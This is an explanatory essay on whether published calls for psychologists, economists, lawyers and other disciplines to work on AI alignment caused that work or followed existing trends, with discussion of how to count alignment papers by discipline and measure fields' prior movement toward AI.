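# Whether calls to other disciplines caused their work on AI alignment or followed existing trends

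## What the appeals asked for and what it means to say they followed a trend

AI alignment is the task of making artificial intelligence systems reliably do what people intend. Most alignment researchers come from machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, but many of the open questions concern human judgment, incentives and rules. Since about 2018, some authors have therefore published appeals for help from psychologists, economists, lawyers and others. Researchers in some of these disciplines later produced alignment work, but the appeals may not have caused it, because the same disciplines were also turning toward AI for unrelated reasons.

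The biggest of those reasons is the large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to read, write and converse in ordinary language. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a model, on 30 November 2022, and it soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). The release gave psychologists and economists a new object of study and a new research tool, which they could take up without any appeal. A rise in a discipline's AI papers after 2022 is therefore weak evidence that any particular text influenced the discipline.

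### The appeals

An appeal is a public text calling for members of a named discipline to work on alignment. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), by two researchers at OpenAI, called for experiments on how well people answer questions about their values. It named experimental psychology, cognitive science, social psychology, economics, political science, neuroscience and law as relevant fields. Later that year, *AI's social sciences deficit* (Sloane and Moss, 2019) called for a wider range of social science, including qualitative methods.

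Economists have received the most requests. Van Merwijk (2018), in *Alignment problems for economists*, suggested preparing a set of problems that economists could start on without learning computer science. Three more requests followed the release of ChatGPT: a research agenda by Siegmann, *Economics and AI Risk* (2023), a passage by the economist Anton Korinek in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), and a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, in *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025). The most recent text in the table, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), surveys ways of using legal rules and methods in the design of AI systems.

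| Date | Author | Discipline | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Van Merwijk | Economics | Work on alignment sub-problems that need little computer science |
| February 2019 | Irving and Askell | Social sciences, neuroscience, law | Run experiments on human judgment for alignment methods |
| 2019 | Sloane and Moss | Social sciences, including qualitative ones | Contribute ideas and expertise to less harmful AI |
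| August 2023 | Siegmann | Economics | Study AI governance and the design of aligned AI |
| September 2024 | Korinek | Economics | Apply economic principles to the alignment problem |
| August 2025 | UK AISI | Economic theory | Model AI systems as strategic agents |
| January 2026 | Kolt and colleagues | Law, with computer science | Use legal rules, interpretation and concepts in alignment |

The appeals addressed different readers. Irving and Askell spoke directly to social scientists and closed by inviting them to contact safety researchers. Sloane and Moss wrote for AI engineers, and van Merwijk for fellow alignment researchers. Few economists are likely to have seen van Merwijk's post, so any influence it had on economics probably came through other people. The appeals also differed greatly in weight. Korinek raised alignment in a short passage on what economists can contribute, while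 UK AISI attached its list to a fund of over £15 million.

A call to economists counts as an appeal here only if it asks for work on alignment, not just on AI. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement that Korinek helped organise. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's "We Must Act Now" (2026), they called for deeper research on AI's economic impacts. If economists responded with papers on jobs and productivity, they would raise the discipline's AI engagement, meaning the share of its papers that mention AI, but add nothing to its alignment work. In *Economists, mobilize*, Becker asks economists to estimate how soon AI could sharply speed up AI research and how soon superintelligence might follow, which is not alignment work either. Siegmann's agenda is partly an appeal, since one part covers making AI systems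 reliably do what humans want, while another covers governance.

The appeals also draw on one another. Sloane and Moss cite Irving and Askell. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for economists that cites work from 2026, copies several of its open questions word for word from UK AISI. If an economist takes up one of those questions after reading the guide, a study that credits only the guide would wrongly leave out UK AISI. Irving and Askell had already named economics and law in 2019, so the later appeals to those two disciplines were not entirely new.

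### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who says that the appeals "rode a trend" may mean any of three things.

**Selection** is the claim that the authors addressed disciplines that were already moving toward AI faster than others. Testing it requires comparing disciplines, because if all of them sped up after 2022, every appeal written after that would address a discipline moving toward AI, however the authors chose it.

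People making these appeals could have selected fields that were already moving toward AI without intending to. Irving and Askell said they wanted people with experience in human cognition, behaviour and ethics, and in designing rigorous experiments. Van Merwijk pointed out that decision theory and game theory came from economics. Neither reason concerns how quickly a field was moving toward AI, though the fields with the right skills may also have been the ones moving fastest. UK AISI came closest to describing its choice in terms of attention when it wrote, in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, that it had deliberately picked areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". That describes neglect by safety researchers, and economic theorists could still have been moving quickly toward AI.

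**No effect** is the claim that the discipline would have published the same alignment work, at the same time, if the appeal had never appeared. Whether this is true doesn't depend on why the author wrote the appeal.

**Reverse order** is the claim that the discipline was already turning to alignment work, and that this prompted the appeal. The legal paper is the clearest candidate. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment an "emerging field", and several of the studies they build on are by members of their own team, so people already doing the work were inviting others to join.

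Other passages are weaker evidence for the reverse order than they first appear. Sloane and Moss wrote that "Technologists are increasingly looking to social scientists", but this describes a movement by technologists. Irving and Askell disclaimed novelty and credited earlier projects, including Factored Cognition, in which teams of people break a hard question into easier ones and reassemble the answers. Ought, an AI safety organisation, ran that project, so it shows safety researchers borrowing from social science and leaves open whether psychologists were turning to AI safety. The guide for economists opens by observing that economists are increasingly interested in AI, but it describes interest in AI's effects on the economy and society. This supports a movement toward AI in general, not toward alignment.

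One of the three claims can be true without another. An author might pick a fast-moving discipline only for its skills, which would be selection without reverse order. An appeal to a discipline with no interest in AI might lead to no work, which would be no effect without selection. Reverse order in one case, such as law, would not show that appeals generally went to the fastest-moving disciplines.

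### Why selection does not imply no effect

Uptake is the alignment work that members of a discipline do after an appeal to it, whatever caused that work. The counterfactual is what they would have done without the appeal. The effect of the appeal is the difference between them:

effect = observed uptake − counterfactual uptake

Researchers with a good enough database can count the observed uptake, but they can only estimate the counterfactual, the uptake that would have occurred without the appeal. They can do so either by extending the discipline's earlier trend or by looking at a comparison discipline that received no appeal.

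Some invented numbers help here. Suppose economists published 10 alignment papers in the two years before an appeal and 55 in the two years after it. Suppose also that, thanks to chatbots, they would have published 40 in those later years anyway. The increase is 45 papers. The background trend, meaning the movement that would have happened without the appeal, accounts for 30 of them and the appeal for 15. Now take a comparison discipline that also began with 10 papers and reached only 12. The gap between the two disciplines is 43 papers, and it splits into two parts:

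55 − 12 = (55 − 40) + (40 − 12) = 15 + 28

The 15 is the effect of the appeal, and the 28 is the lead economics would have had anyway, which comes from selection. A critic who shows that economics was moving faster all along has shown that the 28 is large and that 43 is therefore a bad estimate of the effect, but not that the 15 is zero. If economists had published 40 papers instead of 55, the selection part would still be 28, but the appeal would have had no effect. If they had published 30, the appeal would have discouraged people.

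Selection could even coincide with a larger effect from the appeals. Van Merwijk had talked to economists who were enthusiastic about alignment but saw it as a career risk, because they did not understand the computer science and needed results that economics journals would publish. Both obstacles shrink as a discipline becomes familiar with AI, so an appeal that would have achieved little in a static discipline might then bring many people into alignment work. But an appeal may also have few people left to persuade, if most of the interested researchers would have taken up alignment without it. Deciding between these possibilities requires evidence beyond the speed of the trend.

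If the work began before the appeal, the order also doesn't settle whether the appeal had an effect. A survey of existing work can still bring in newcomers, and Kolt and colleagues included a list of open questions for researchers entering the field.

### Amount, date and content

An appeal can change what a discipline publishes in more than one way, and a single count of papers can confuse them.

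An effect on amount means additional alignment papers by people who would otherwise not have written about AI at all. Van Merwijk had something like this in mind when he hoped to draw on economists who "would otherwise have worked on something different". He argued that preparing a problem for economists might be worthwhile even if the problem had only a small chance of mattering, since they would not otherwise work on alignment.

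An appeal has an effect on content when it leads researchers who would have written about AI anyway to choose an alignment question over another AI question. Becker hopes for a similar change when he urges economists to leave behind applied studies of "yesterday's AI", though he wants them to turn to forecasting rather than alignment.

Suppose that without an appeal, a discipline would have published 1,000 AI papers, 20 of them on alignment. If an appeal adds 15 new alignment papers, the discipline publishes 1,015 AI papers, 35 of them on alignment. If the appeal instead turns 15 existing AI projects toward alignment, the total stays at 1,000, with 35 on alignment. Telling the two cases apart therefore requires counting the discipline's other AI papers as well. Even then, ordinary variation from year to year can easily hide a difference of 15 in 1,000.

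An appeal can affect timing by making the same work happen sooner. This was part of Irving and Askell's case. They expected research on machines and research on people to merge as AI improved, and argued that starting the human experiments earlier would give the field a head start. On that view, an appeal could be worthwhile even if every experiment would eventually have taken place without it.

An appeal's effect on when papers appear is the easiest to misread. Suppose an appeal brings 15 papers forward from 2025 to 2023. The count for 2023 is then 15 higher than it would have been, the count for 2025 is 15 lower, and the total does not change. A study that stops at the end of 2024 would find 15 extra papers and wrongly conclude that the appeal had added to the total. A study that looks only at the total through 2026 would find no difference and miss the change in timing. A test therefore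 has to state the period it covers and follow the yearly counts long enough to include the later shortfall.

### What would count for and against each claim

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Before the appeals, AI engagement grew faster in the disciplines that authors addressed than in others | It grew at the same rate or more slowly |
| No effect | Alignment work keeps to its earlier trend and in step with comparison disciplines, in a test that could have detected an effect worth having | Alignment work departs from both after a plausible delay, or researchers credibly trace their projects to the appeal |
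| Reverse order | The discipline was visibly moving before the appeal, and the author gives that movement as a reason for writing | The movement began only afterwards, or the author wrote for some other reason |

The delay in the middle row is the publication lag, the time between starting a project and its appearance as a preprint or article. If a dozen alignment papers by psychologists appear within a few weeks of an appeal, most of the projects must have begun before anyone could have read it, so the burst is evidence of a trend already under way rather than an effect of the appeal. A rise that begins after a typical project has had time to be finished and published fits an effect better, unless something else happened in the meantime. For an appeal from 2019, the release of ChatGPT is the obvious alternative explanation.

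The condition about detection in the same row matters because alignment papers are a small part of any discipline's output. A discipline that publishes four a year could publish six the next year by chance, and an appeal that produced two more papers would look no different. In such a small series, the line would often stay flat even if the appeal had raised the discipline's alignment work by half, so a flat line supports the no-effect claim only when the test would have detected an increase of that size.

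## Counting alignment work by discipline

To test whether an appeal had an effect, a researcher needs a yearly count of alignment papers by members of the discipline it addressed. Building one means choosing a database, defining alignment work, identifying the papers that fit the definition, assigning each paper to a discipline and dividing by the discipline's total output. These choices affect how large a response appears to be, and sometimes when it appears to begin.

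### Choosing a database

The database has to cover the places where members of the discipline publish. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences and post early versions on arXiv, a free online repository. Psychologists publish mainly in journals, so a count of machine learning conferences would miss an alignment experiment published there. Economists often circulate working papers for years before a journal accepts them, so a count of journals might pick up their papers late.

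Very large databases avoid some of these problems. The Merged Academic Corpus, which the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University helps maintain, holds over 280 million articles. According to the Observatory's *Documentation*, however, 51% of them have no available abstract, and the data for recent years are incomplete. The missing abstracts leave little text to classify, and the gaps in recent data could make a response to an appeal seem to fade.

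The same study may also appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, left arXiv out of their count of conference papers partly to avoid counting work twice. A test of timing works better if it keeps the preprints, merges the versions of each study and uses the earliest date. The Merged Academic Corpus does this but records only the year, which is too coarse for testing the effect of a recent appeal.

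### Defining alignment work

Most existing counts measure "AI safety", a broader label that overlaps with alignment work. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools* includes alignment with human values in its definition, but also robustness (performing well on unusual or hostile inputs), explainability and unwanted bias. The definition ordinarily excludes research agendas, which helps here because a paper calling for other disciplines to work on alignment could otherwise be counted as a response to its own call. It also excludes normative arguments about ethics and most work on public policy. A count using this definition would include much computer science outside alignment, yet could miss much of what philosophers and lawyers contribute.

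A definition closer to the question would count a paper if it is mainly about how to make an AI system do what people intend, or how well people can state, judge or supervise what it does. It would include an experiment on whether people can judge a debate between two AI systems. It would also include an economist's model of how to reward a system whose goals differ from its owner's, even if the word "alignment" never appears in it. It would exclude a study that only uses a chatbot to sort interview transcripts.

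### Sorting the papers

The simplest way to find alignment papers is to search for keywords. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, adjusted their searches until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant. This limits how many irrelevant papers are counted but gives no estimate of how many relevant ones the searches missed.

The Emerging Technology Observatory instead trained a classifier to identify safety research. Its staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand, and when other researchers independently labelled 256 of them, the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. In tests, 73.1% of the articles the classifier marked as safety research were safety research (precision), and it identified 79.8% of all the safety research articles (recall).

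*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to identify safety papers in two stages. In the first, the model read each title and abstract and classified the paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, keeping doubtful cases for the second stage. A longer prompt then removed papers in which safety was only a minor point, which cut the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182. When a different model repeated the work, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time at the first stage but only 85% at the second. Much of that 85% agreement would be expected by chance, since most papers pass the second stage. The number of safety papers is therefore less certain than the 98% suggests.

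### Assigning a paper to a discipline

Suppose a psychologist and three computer scientists test how often people notice a chatbot's false answers, and publish the result at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The psychologist has a doctorate in psychology and works in a psychology department. Whether the paper counts as psychology depends on the counting rule, and under one rule it also depends on where the psychologist works.

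| Rule | Psychology's count | Its count if the psychologist works at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Journal or conference | 0 | 0 |
| Department | 1 | 0 |
| Doctoral training | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who divides credit equally among the four authors would replace each 1 with 0.25.

Sorting papers by journal takes little effort and shows whether a discipline's editors and reviewers accept alignment work. But if every psychologist who responded to a call for alignment work published only at machine learning conferences, psychology's count would stay at zero.

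Sorting by department would count those psychologists as long as they stayed in their departments. If an appeal persuades some of them to take jobs at AI companies, their papers drop out of the count even though the appeal worked. Many papers also list only a university, not a department. Kolt and colleagues' paper on legal alignment has seventeen authors, and none of their affiliations names a law faculty. One of them, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, is listed there only under Carnegie Mellon University, but *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) also lists Kasirzadeh's affiliation with the university's philosophy department. Sorting by department would therefore count the second paper as philosophy but not the first.

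Classifying authors by doctoral training fits the definition of uptake best, because their classification stays the same wherever they work or publish. It also takes the most work. The Merged Academic Corpus lists authors' names and organisations but not their degrees, so someone would have to look up each author's CV or dissertation. That is feasible for a few hundred alignment papers, but not for a discipline's whole output. The rule also needs an exception for doctoral students, who may be among the most likely to change topic.

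Some databases assign disciplines from the text of the article. The Emerging Technology Observatory scores each article's similarity to a list of subjects and keeps the three disciplines with the highest scores. The NeurIPS paper might count as psychology because of its wording, but so might a paper on human judgment by four computer scientists. This method measures the subject of the work, so it doesn't show whether the people addressed by an appeal did the work.

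### Dividing by total output

Dividing a discipline's count of alignment papers by its total output prevents ordinary growth in publishing from looking like a response to the calls. The count and the total have to define the discipline in the same way. If the count includes psychologists at AI companies but the total covers only psychology journals, the share will rise as psychologists move into industry, even if they are no more likely than before to work on alignment.

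Measured growth also depends on whether alignment papers are counted as a share of a discipline's AI papers or of all its papers. In a hypothetical discipline, alignment papers double from 10 to 20, AI papers rise from 1,000 to 4,000, and total output rises from 50,000 to 60,000 papers. Alignment's share of all papers then grows from 0.02% to 0.033%, but its share of AI papers falls from 1% to 0.5%. The discipline is doing more alignment work, but its AI research as a whole is growing faster. A study of an appeal's effect should report both shares.

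### What the existing counts show

Juric and colleagues searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 and found that the number rose markedly from 2015, before any of the appeals. Their searches covered explainability, fairness and privacy as well as value alignment, and explainability contributed most of the growth. Because the increase was measured across this broad technical field, it is only weak evidence about alignment.

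The Emerging Technology Observatory's series is also broad. *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 AI safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022. Annual output grew by 315% over that period, but safety articles made up only about 2% of AI research. An update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, put the total for 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000, still about 2% of AI research, with an especially big jump in 2023.

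The latest release of the Emerging Technology Observatory's data covers 2019 to 2024. On its *AI safety* page, American organisations account for 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. The Observatory's country figures for all AI research imply about 1.85 million articles, so the safety share would be close to 3%. Part of the apparent rise in that share could come from rounding or from changes to the data between releases.

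Silva's definition is much narrower. It covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and puts most research on robustness and explanation in a separate class. Among 69,290 papers at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of accepted papers) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. A separate count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers three of the same conferences and shows a similar rise.

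| Year | Silva, ten conferences | *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | not covered | 9 (0.3%) |
| 2020 | 34 (0.5%) | 26 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 160 (1.5%) | 101 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 580 (4.0%) | 370 (4.2%) |
| 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 744 (6.1%) |
| 2026 | not covered | 999 (8.3%), without NeurIPS |

The agreement between the two counts is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share many papers and were made with closely related language models and similar categories. Still, both show growth accelerating most sharply between 2023 and 2024. That fits a delayed response to ChatGPT and is about five years after Irving and Askell's appeal to social scientists.

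The choice of definition explains much of the difference between the broad and narrow counts. Silva found that only 27.3% of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety met the narrower definition. Under the new labels, 31% fell under reliability and 32.1% under general machine learning.

A timing test could give opposite results depending on how broadly AI safety is defined. *AI Safety for Everyone* uses a broad definition. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", added others by following references, and reduced 2,783 candidates to 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and publications had been increasing since 2016. In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched only for the exact phrases "AI safety" and "safe AI"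 and analysed 608 documents from 1995 to mid-2025. On a broad definition, growth was well under way before the first appeal, but the narrow counts show hardly any safety papers at the main conferences until 2023.

### The missing breakdown by authors' discipline

None of these counts groups alignment work by its authors' disciplines. The Emerging Technology Observatory divides its safety articles by country and organisation, and Silva divides papers by conference, topic and method. Azmi and colleagues group documents by the subject area of the publication, and report that most fall under computer science, engineering and mathematics. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) lists psychology, philosophy and law among the disciplines whose ideas appear in alignment research, but computer scientists can borrow an idea from psychology without any psychologist taking part.

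*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) came closest to the missing breakdown. The study covered 101,919 arXiv papers on AI from 2014 to 2024 and classified each author by their earlier publications. It assigned an author to one broad group, such as computer science and engineering or the social sciences and humanities, if at least 90% of their publications fell into that group, and gave other authors two labels. It then measured how much of each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion dealt with ethical or social concerns. Teams that included social scientists or humanists, but no natural scientists, produced 25.7% of this material in 2014 and 3.8% in 2024.

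That decline doesn't show that social scientists ignored the appeals. The measure covers healthcare and misinformation as well as safety, and social scientists' share could have fallen even as they published more papers, if computer scientists' output grew faster. The measure also puts psychologists, economists and lawyers in a single category with historians. The researchers chose arXiv because they wanted to study technical work, so the data leave out most of the journals where those disciplines publish.

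These data aren't broken down by discipline, so they can't show whether psychologists or economists did more alignment work after the appeals to them, or whether either group did more than a discipline that received no appeal. Computer scientists alone could have produced the whole 38-fold rise in Silva's safety papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* attributes most of the growth to researchers outside the established safety organisations, but they could also be computer scientists. Silva found human studies in only 1.1% of safety papers, about 24 of the 2,182. This suggests that the kind of experiments Irving and Askell wanted are rare at these conferences, though psychologists may have published them in journals.

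A better count could start from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex*, which adds an AI safety label to records in OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work. A researcher could check the labelled papers against a narrower definition and look up the authors' training. But the label applies only to articles that another classifier has marked as AI research. That classifier might miss an experiment in which people stand in for AI systems, so the search would have to extend beyond the labelled papers.

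### Errors that can look like uptake

"Alignment" and "safety" have other meanings. In image processing, alignment can mean lining up two pictures. Psychologists use the word for the way people adopt each other's vocabulary in conversation, and economists speak of aligning incentives within a firm. A keyword search may return papers on all of these topics if they also mention AI.

Such errors increase as a discipline writes more about AI. If 2% of AI articles receive the Emerging Technology Observatory's safety label and 26.9% of those labels are wrong, then about 5 in every 1,000 AI articles are labeled by mistake. Suppose this rate holds in a discipline that publishes 1,000 AI papers a year, 5 of them on safety. The classifier finds about 4 of the 5 and adds 5 mistakes, for a count of 9. If the discipline's AI papers then triple while its safety work stays the same, the count roughly doubles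 to 19 because of the background trend alone. Researchers can correct the counts by checking a sample from each discipline by hand, both before and after the appeal, to measure the errors.

Changes in vocabulary can also distort the count. As researchers wrote more about chatbots after 2022, they also wrote more about "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that older work on reward modelling continued under the name RLHF. A keyword list from 2019 would miss some of the later papers, while a list written today might miss some of the earlier ones and exaggerate the rise. Classifiers can have the same problem. The Emerging Technology Observatory used publication year as one of the clues when training its classifier, so a change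 from one year to the next may partly reflect the method.

Researchers may also give old work a new label. A psychologist who studied trust in automated systems in 2017 could run much the same experiment in 2024 and present it as alignment research. A call to the discipline may have prompted the new label, but the discipline would be doing no more alignment work than before. One way to detect this is to remove the dates and the words "alignment" and "safety" from a sample of abstracts, then ask readers which studies meet the definition of alignment work. If the number of papers using those words rises but the number that readers select does not, the discipline has changed its vocabulary more than its research.

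## Measuring how fast each discipline was already moving toward AI

Judging an appeal's effect requires comparing the number of alignment papers that followed it with the number expected from the existing trend. One way to estimate the expected number is to measure how fast the discipline was moving toward AI before the appeal and project that trend forward.

### Projecting the trend

In most disciplines, the share of papers involving AI has grown roughly as money does under compound interest, by a percentage of itself each year:

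share after *t* years = starting share × (1 + *g*)^*t*

Here *g* is the annual growth rate. This kind of growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a researcher can fit a line to the years before the appeal and extend it into the years after.

An appeal's apparent effect depends heavily on the assumed shape of the earlier growth. Suppose that 0.5% of a discipline's papers mentioned AI in 2014, 1% did in 2018 and 2% did in 2022, and that an appeal came out in early 2019. An analyst who assumed that the share would keep rising by half a point every four years would expect 1.5% in 2022, and might credit the extra half point to the appeal. If the analyst instead assumed that the share would keep doubling every four years, the trend would account for the full 2%.

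The projection also depends on which years are used to fit the line. Outside the physical sciences, the use of AI in research began to grow quickly only around 2016, so a test of an appeal from February 2019 has about three years of faster growth to draw on. Fitting the line to a longer period includes the slow years and makes the projection too low. A discipline that stood at 1% in 2016 would reach 1.6% by 2022 if it grew by 8% a year, but 3.8% if it grew by 25% a year. Fitting the line to 2016–2018 alone avoids that problem but leaves only three data points, so a single unusual year could change the projection a lot.

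The result is a projection of AI papers in general. To project alignment papers from it, the researcher has to make an assumption about what fraction of AI papers would have concerned alignment, such as that it stayed the same.

### Mentioning AI and using it

Researchers have measured a discipline's movement toward AI mainly by AI engagement, the share of papers that mention AI, and AI adoption, the share that use it as a research method. If a psychologist trains a program to sort interview transcripts, the resulting paper counts toward both measures. An economics paper that uses ordinary statistics to study how chatbots affect wages counts only toward engagement.

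Engagement and adoption can grow at different rates. Suppose a discipline publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 30 use AI and another 50 only discuss it. Adoption is 3%, and engagement, which counts both groups, is 8%. If the papers that use AI double to 60 after ChatGPT and those that only discuss it triple to 150, adoption doubles to 6% while engagement grows 2.6 times, to 21%.

Engagement is usually the better baseline for testing the effect of an appeal. Many of the experiments that Irving and Askell asked for need only human participants and ordinary statistics, so they would not appear in a measure of adoption. But engagement also rises with papers unrelated to alignment, such as those on students who cheat with chatbots. Adoption is still useful as a rough sign of how many people in a discipline have got past the unfamiliar computer science that put off van Merwijk's economists.

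### How much each field uses AI

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) is the largest study to separate the two measures. It analyses about 227 million articles, books, chapters, dissertations and preprints from OpenAlex, published from 1960 to 2024, and divides them into four broad domains and 46 fields.

To measure adoption, the team put each abstract through a language model twice. The model first copied out the sentences describing the study's methods. It then received only those sentences, listed the methods and marked whether any involved AI. Splitting the task was meant to stop the model from counting papers that mention AI only in passing. To measure engagement, the team searched for 60 terms that four colleagues from sociology, archaeology, law and media studies had all classed as AI-related.

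Both measures are percentages of the works that report some research method, so they leave out much of economics. The team instructed its human coders to treat a paper that only develops a theory as having no method. A paper that proves a theorem about how to reward an AI system would therefore not count toward adoption, although UK AISI asks for such work in its list.

The list of 60 terms probably also understates engagement in the social sciences. It includes "machine learning", "random forest" and "large language model", but not "ChatGPT" or "artificial intelligence" on its own, so an abstract about artificial intelligence and inequality that names no particular technique would not count. Even so, Castro-Torres and colleagues found that engagement stayed above adoption throughout in the social sciences and humanities, which they attribute to papers that comment on or criticise AI. The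 two measures were close until 2002 in the life sciences and until 2014 in the health sciences.

### How far to trust the adoption figures

Five people checked the classifier on 911 abstracts, with three reading each abstract. The classifier had a precision of 83.0% and a recall of 96.2% against the labels these coders agreed on. These figures rose to 85.8% and 97.9% against a second set of labels, which the coders settled on after comparing their own with the model's. The task was also hard for the coders, who agreed with one another 75.4% of the time when sorting methods into AI and non-AI.

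The paper also reports 6.7% false negatives and 0.88% false positives, and concludes from these rates that it is unlikely to overestimate adoption. The two rates seem to have been swapped. The classifier's recall is higher than its precision, so it must wrongly include more works than it misses, and the published precision and recall fit 6.7% false positives almost exactly. Typical mistakes included reviews that discuss AI without using it and phrases such as "artificial limb". Such reviews are probably more common in disciplines where AI is a frequent topic, so some apparent adoption in the social sciences may only be discussion of AI.

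The recall figure is probably too high for the full collection. The team deliberately chose a sample in which the model had marked about a third of the abstracts as using AI, but in most fields the real proportion is below 5%. Unmarked works, where the model could have missed AI, therefore make up a much larger share of the collection than of the sample.

Abstracts also leave out many methods. When the team ran a similar procedure on the methods sections of 347,522 articles in the journal *PLOS ONE*, it found AI in 7.6% of them, compared with 2.1% when it used only the abstracts. For the social sciences and humanities, the figures were 11.2% and 2.4%. Adoption is therefore probably higher than the main results suggest, though *PLOS ONE* publishes an unusually large amount of quantitative work.

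The same comparison gives different growth rates for abstracts and full texts. Between the years up to 2019 and the period 2020–2024, the share of *PLOS ONE* articles using AI about quadrupled according to their abstracts (from 1.1% to 4.6%), but little more than doubled according to their full texts (from 5.6% to 12.4%). Castro-Torres and colleagues conclude that both methods show the same upward trend, and suggest that authors have become more standardised in how they report AI methods. If so, part of the growth in abstracts comes from authors naming methods they would once have left out. A background trend estimated from abstracts could then be too steep, and a test that used it might miss a real effect of an appeal.

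### Adoption in 2024

AI adoption in the physical sciences and engineering began to grow steadily in the late 1980s and rose sharply around 2015. In the other three domains, it grew more slowly from the 1990s and accelerated around 2016, more than two years before Irving and Askell published their appeal. Adoption still differed widely between domains in 2024.

| Domain | AI adoption in 2024 | Field with the highest adoption |
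|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 10.7% | Computer science, 23.5% |
| Life sciences | 4.4% | Neuroscience, 10% |
| Health sciences | 3.8% | Cardiology, 5.4% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | Business, management and accounting, 5.7% |

AI adoption was below 1% in both education and the arts and humanities. Castro-Torres and colleagues chart psychology and economics but give no percentages for them. Both must have been below 5.7%, the figure for business, which had the highest adoption in the social sciences and humanities.

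Neuroscience stands out among the disciplines that received an appeal, but its figure may be too high because a classifier could mistake some papers about networks of real neurons for work with artificial ones. The 911 hand-checked abstracts are too few to show whether this happened often.

A field's average can also hide large differences within it. In most fields, the five most common topics make up a larger share of AI-based papers than of other papers, by about 20 percentage points. If adoption in psychology is concentrated in brain imaging, for example, the experimental psychologists Irving and Askell addressed may have been moving toward AI much more slowly than psychology's average suggests.

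### Engagement before ChatGPT

*Oil & Water?* (Duede, Dolan and colleagues, 2024) measured engagement with AI from 1985 to 2022, so nearly all its data predate ChatGPT. The researchers searched the abstracts of roughly 80 million papers in 20 fields for a list of AI terms. They started the list with a few obvious terms, used a program to find words that appear in similar contexts, and had AI experts remove the misleading ones. A paper counted if its abstract contained any term on the list, whether its authors had built, used or criticised an AI system.

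By 2022, nearly 9% of the papers mentioned AI. That share had grown by 1,293% since 1985, which the paper describes as roughly thirteenfold, and it had risen quickly in every field. This is strong evidence that the turn to AI began well before chatbots made it obvious. Any test of whether the 2018 and 2019 appeals had an effect has to account for both that earlier growth and ChatGPT.

Duede and colleagues measured how evenly AI papers were spread over each field's journals and conferences, since rapid growth could come from a few new AI journals while the rest of the discipline carried on as before. Their score is 0 if a single outlet publishes all of the field's AI papers and 1 if every outlet publishes AI papers in equal proportion. The score rose rapidly in every field over the last decade of the data, so readers of ordinary psychology and economics journals were probably seeing more AI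 papers too.

As AI papers spread through a field, however, they came to resemble computer science more and the rest of the field less. This kind of growth might produce few of the experiments on human judgment that Irving and Askell wanted, since those experiments use psychology's own methods.

Duede and colleagues left out law, sociology and geography because the database covered them unevenly from year to year. The omission of law matters most here because Irving and Askell named it in 2019 and Kolt and colleagues addressed it again in 2026. Duede and colleagues' study can't show how fast law was already moving toward AI before either appeal.

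### What changed after ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on timing for the years after 2022 comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They used a trained language model to find papers that applied AI methods among 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They divided the record into eras beginning in 1980, 2015 and 2023, and fitted an exponential curve to each. Growth was faster in each successive era.

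Their monthly figures show that the share of papers using AI kept growing at about its earlier pace for a while after ChatGPT's release, then sped up markedly across the disciplines. Hao and colleagues attribute the delay to the time researchers needed to take up the new tools and get their papers through peer review. Growth has continued since. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which shows that AI publications in the natural sciences rose by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025.

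This delay could easily distort a test of the later appeals. Siegmann's agenda for economists appeared in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT. If economics followed the same pattern as the natural sciences, a trend fitted to the years before 2023 would have predicted its AI papers well at first, then started to predict too few at about the time when the first responses to Siegmann could have appeared. But Hao and colleagues left out psychology, economics and the other social sciences, so the length of the delay in those fields is unknown.

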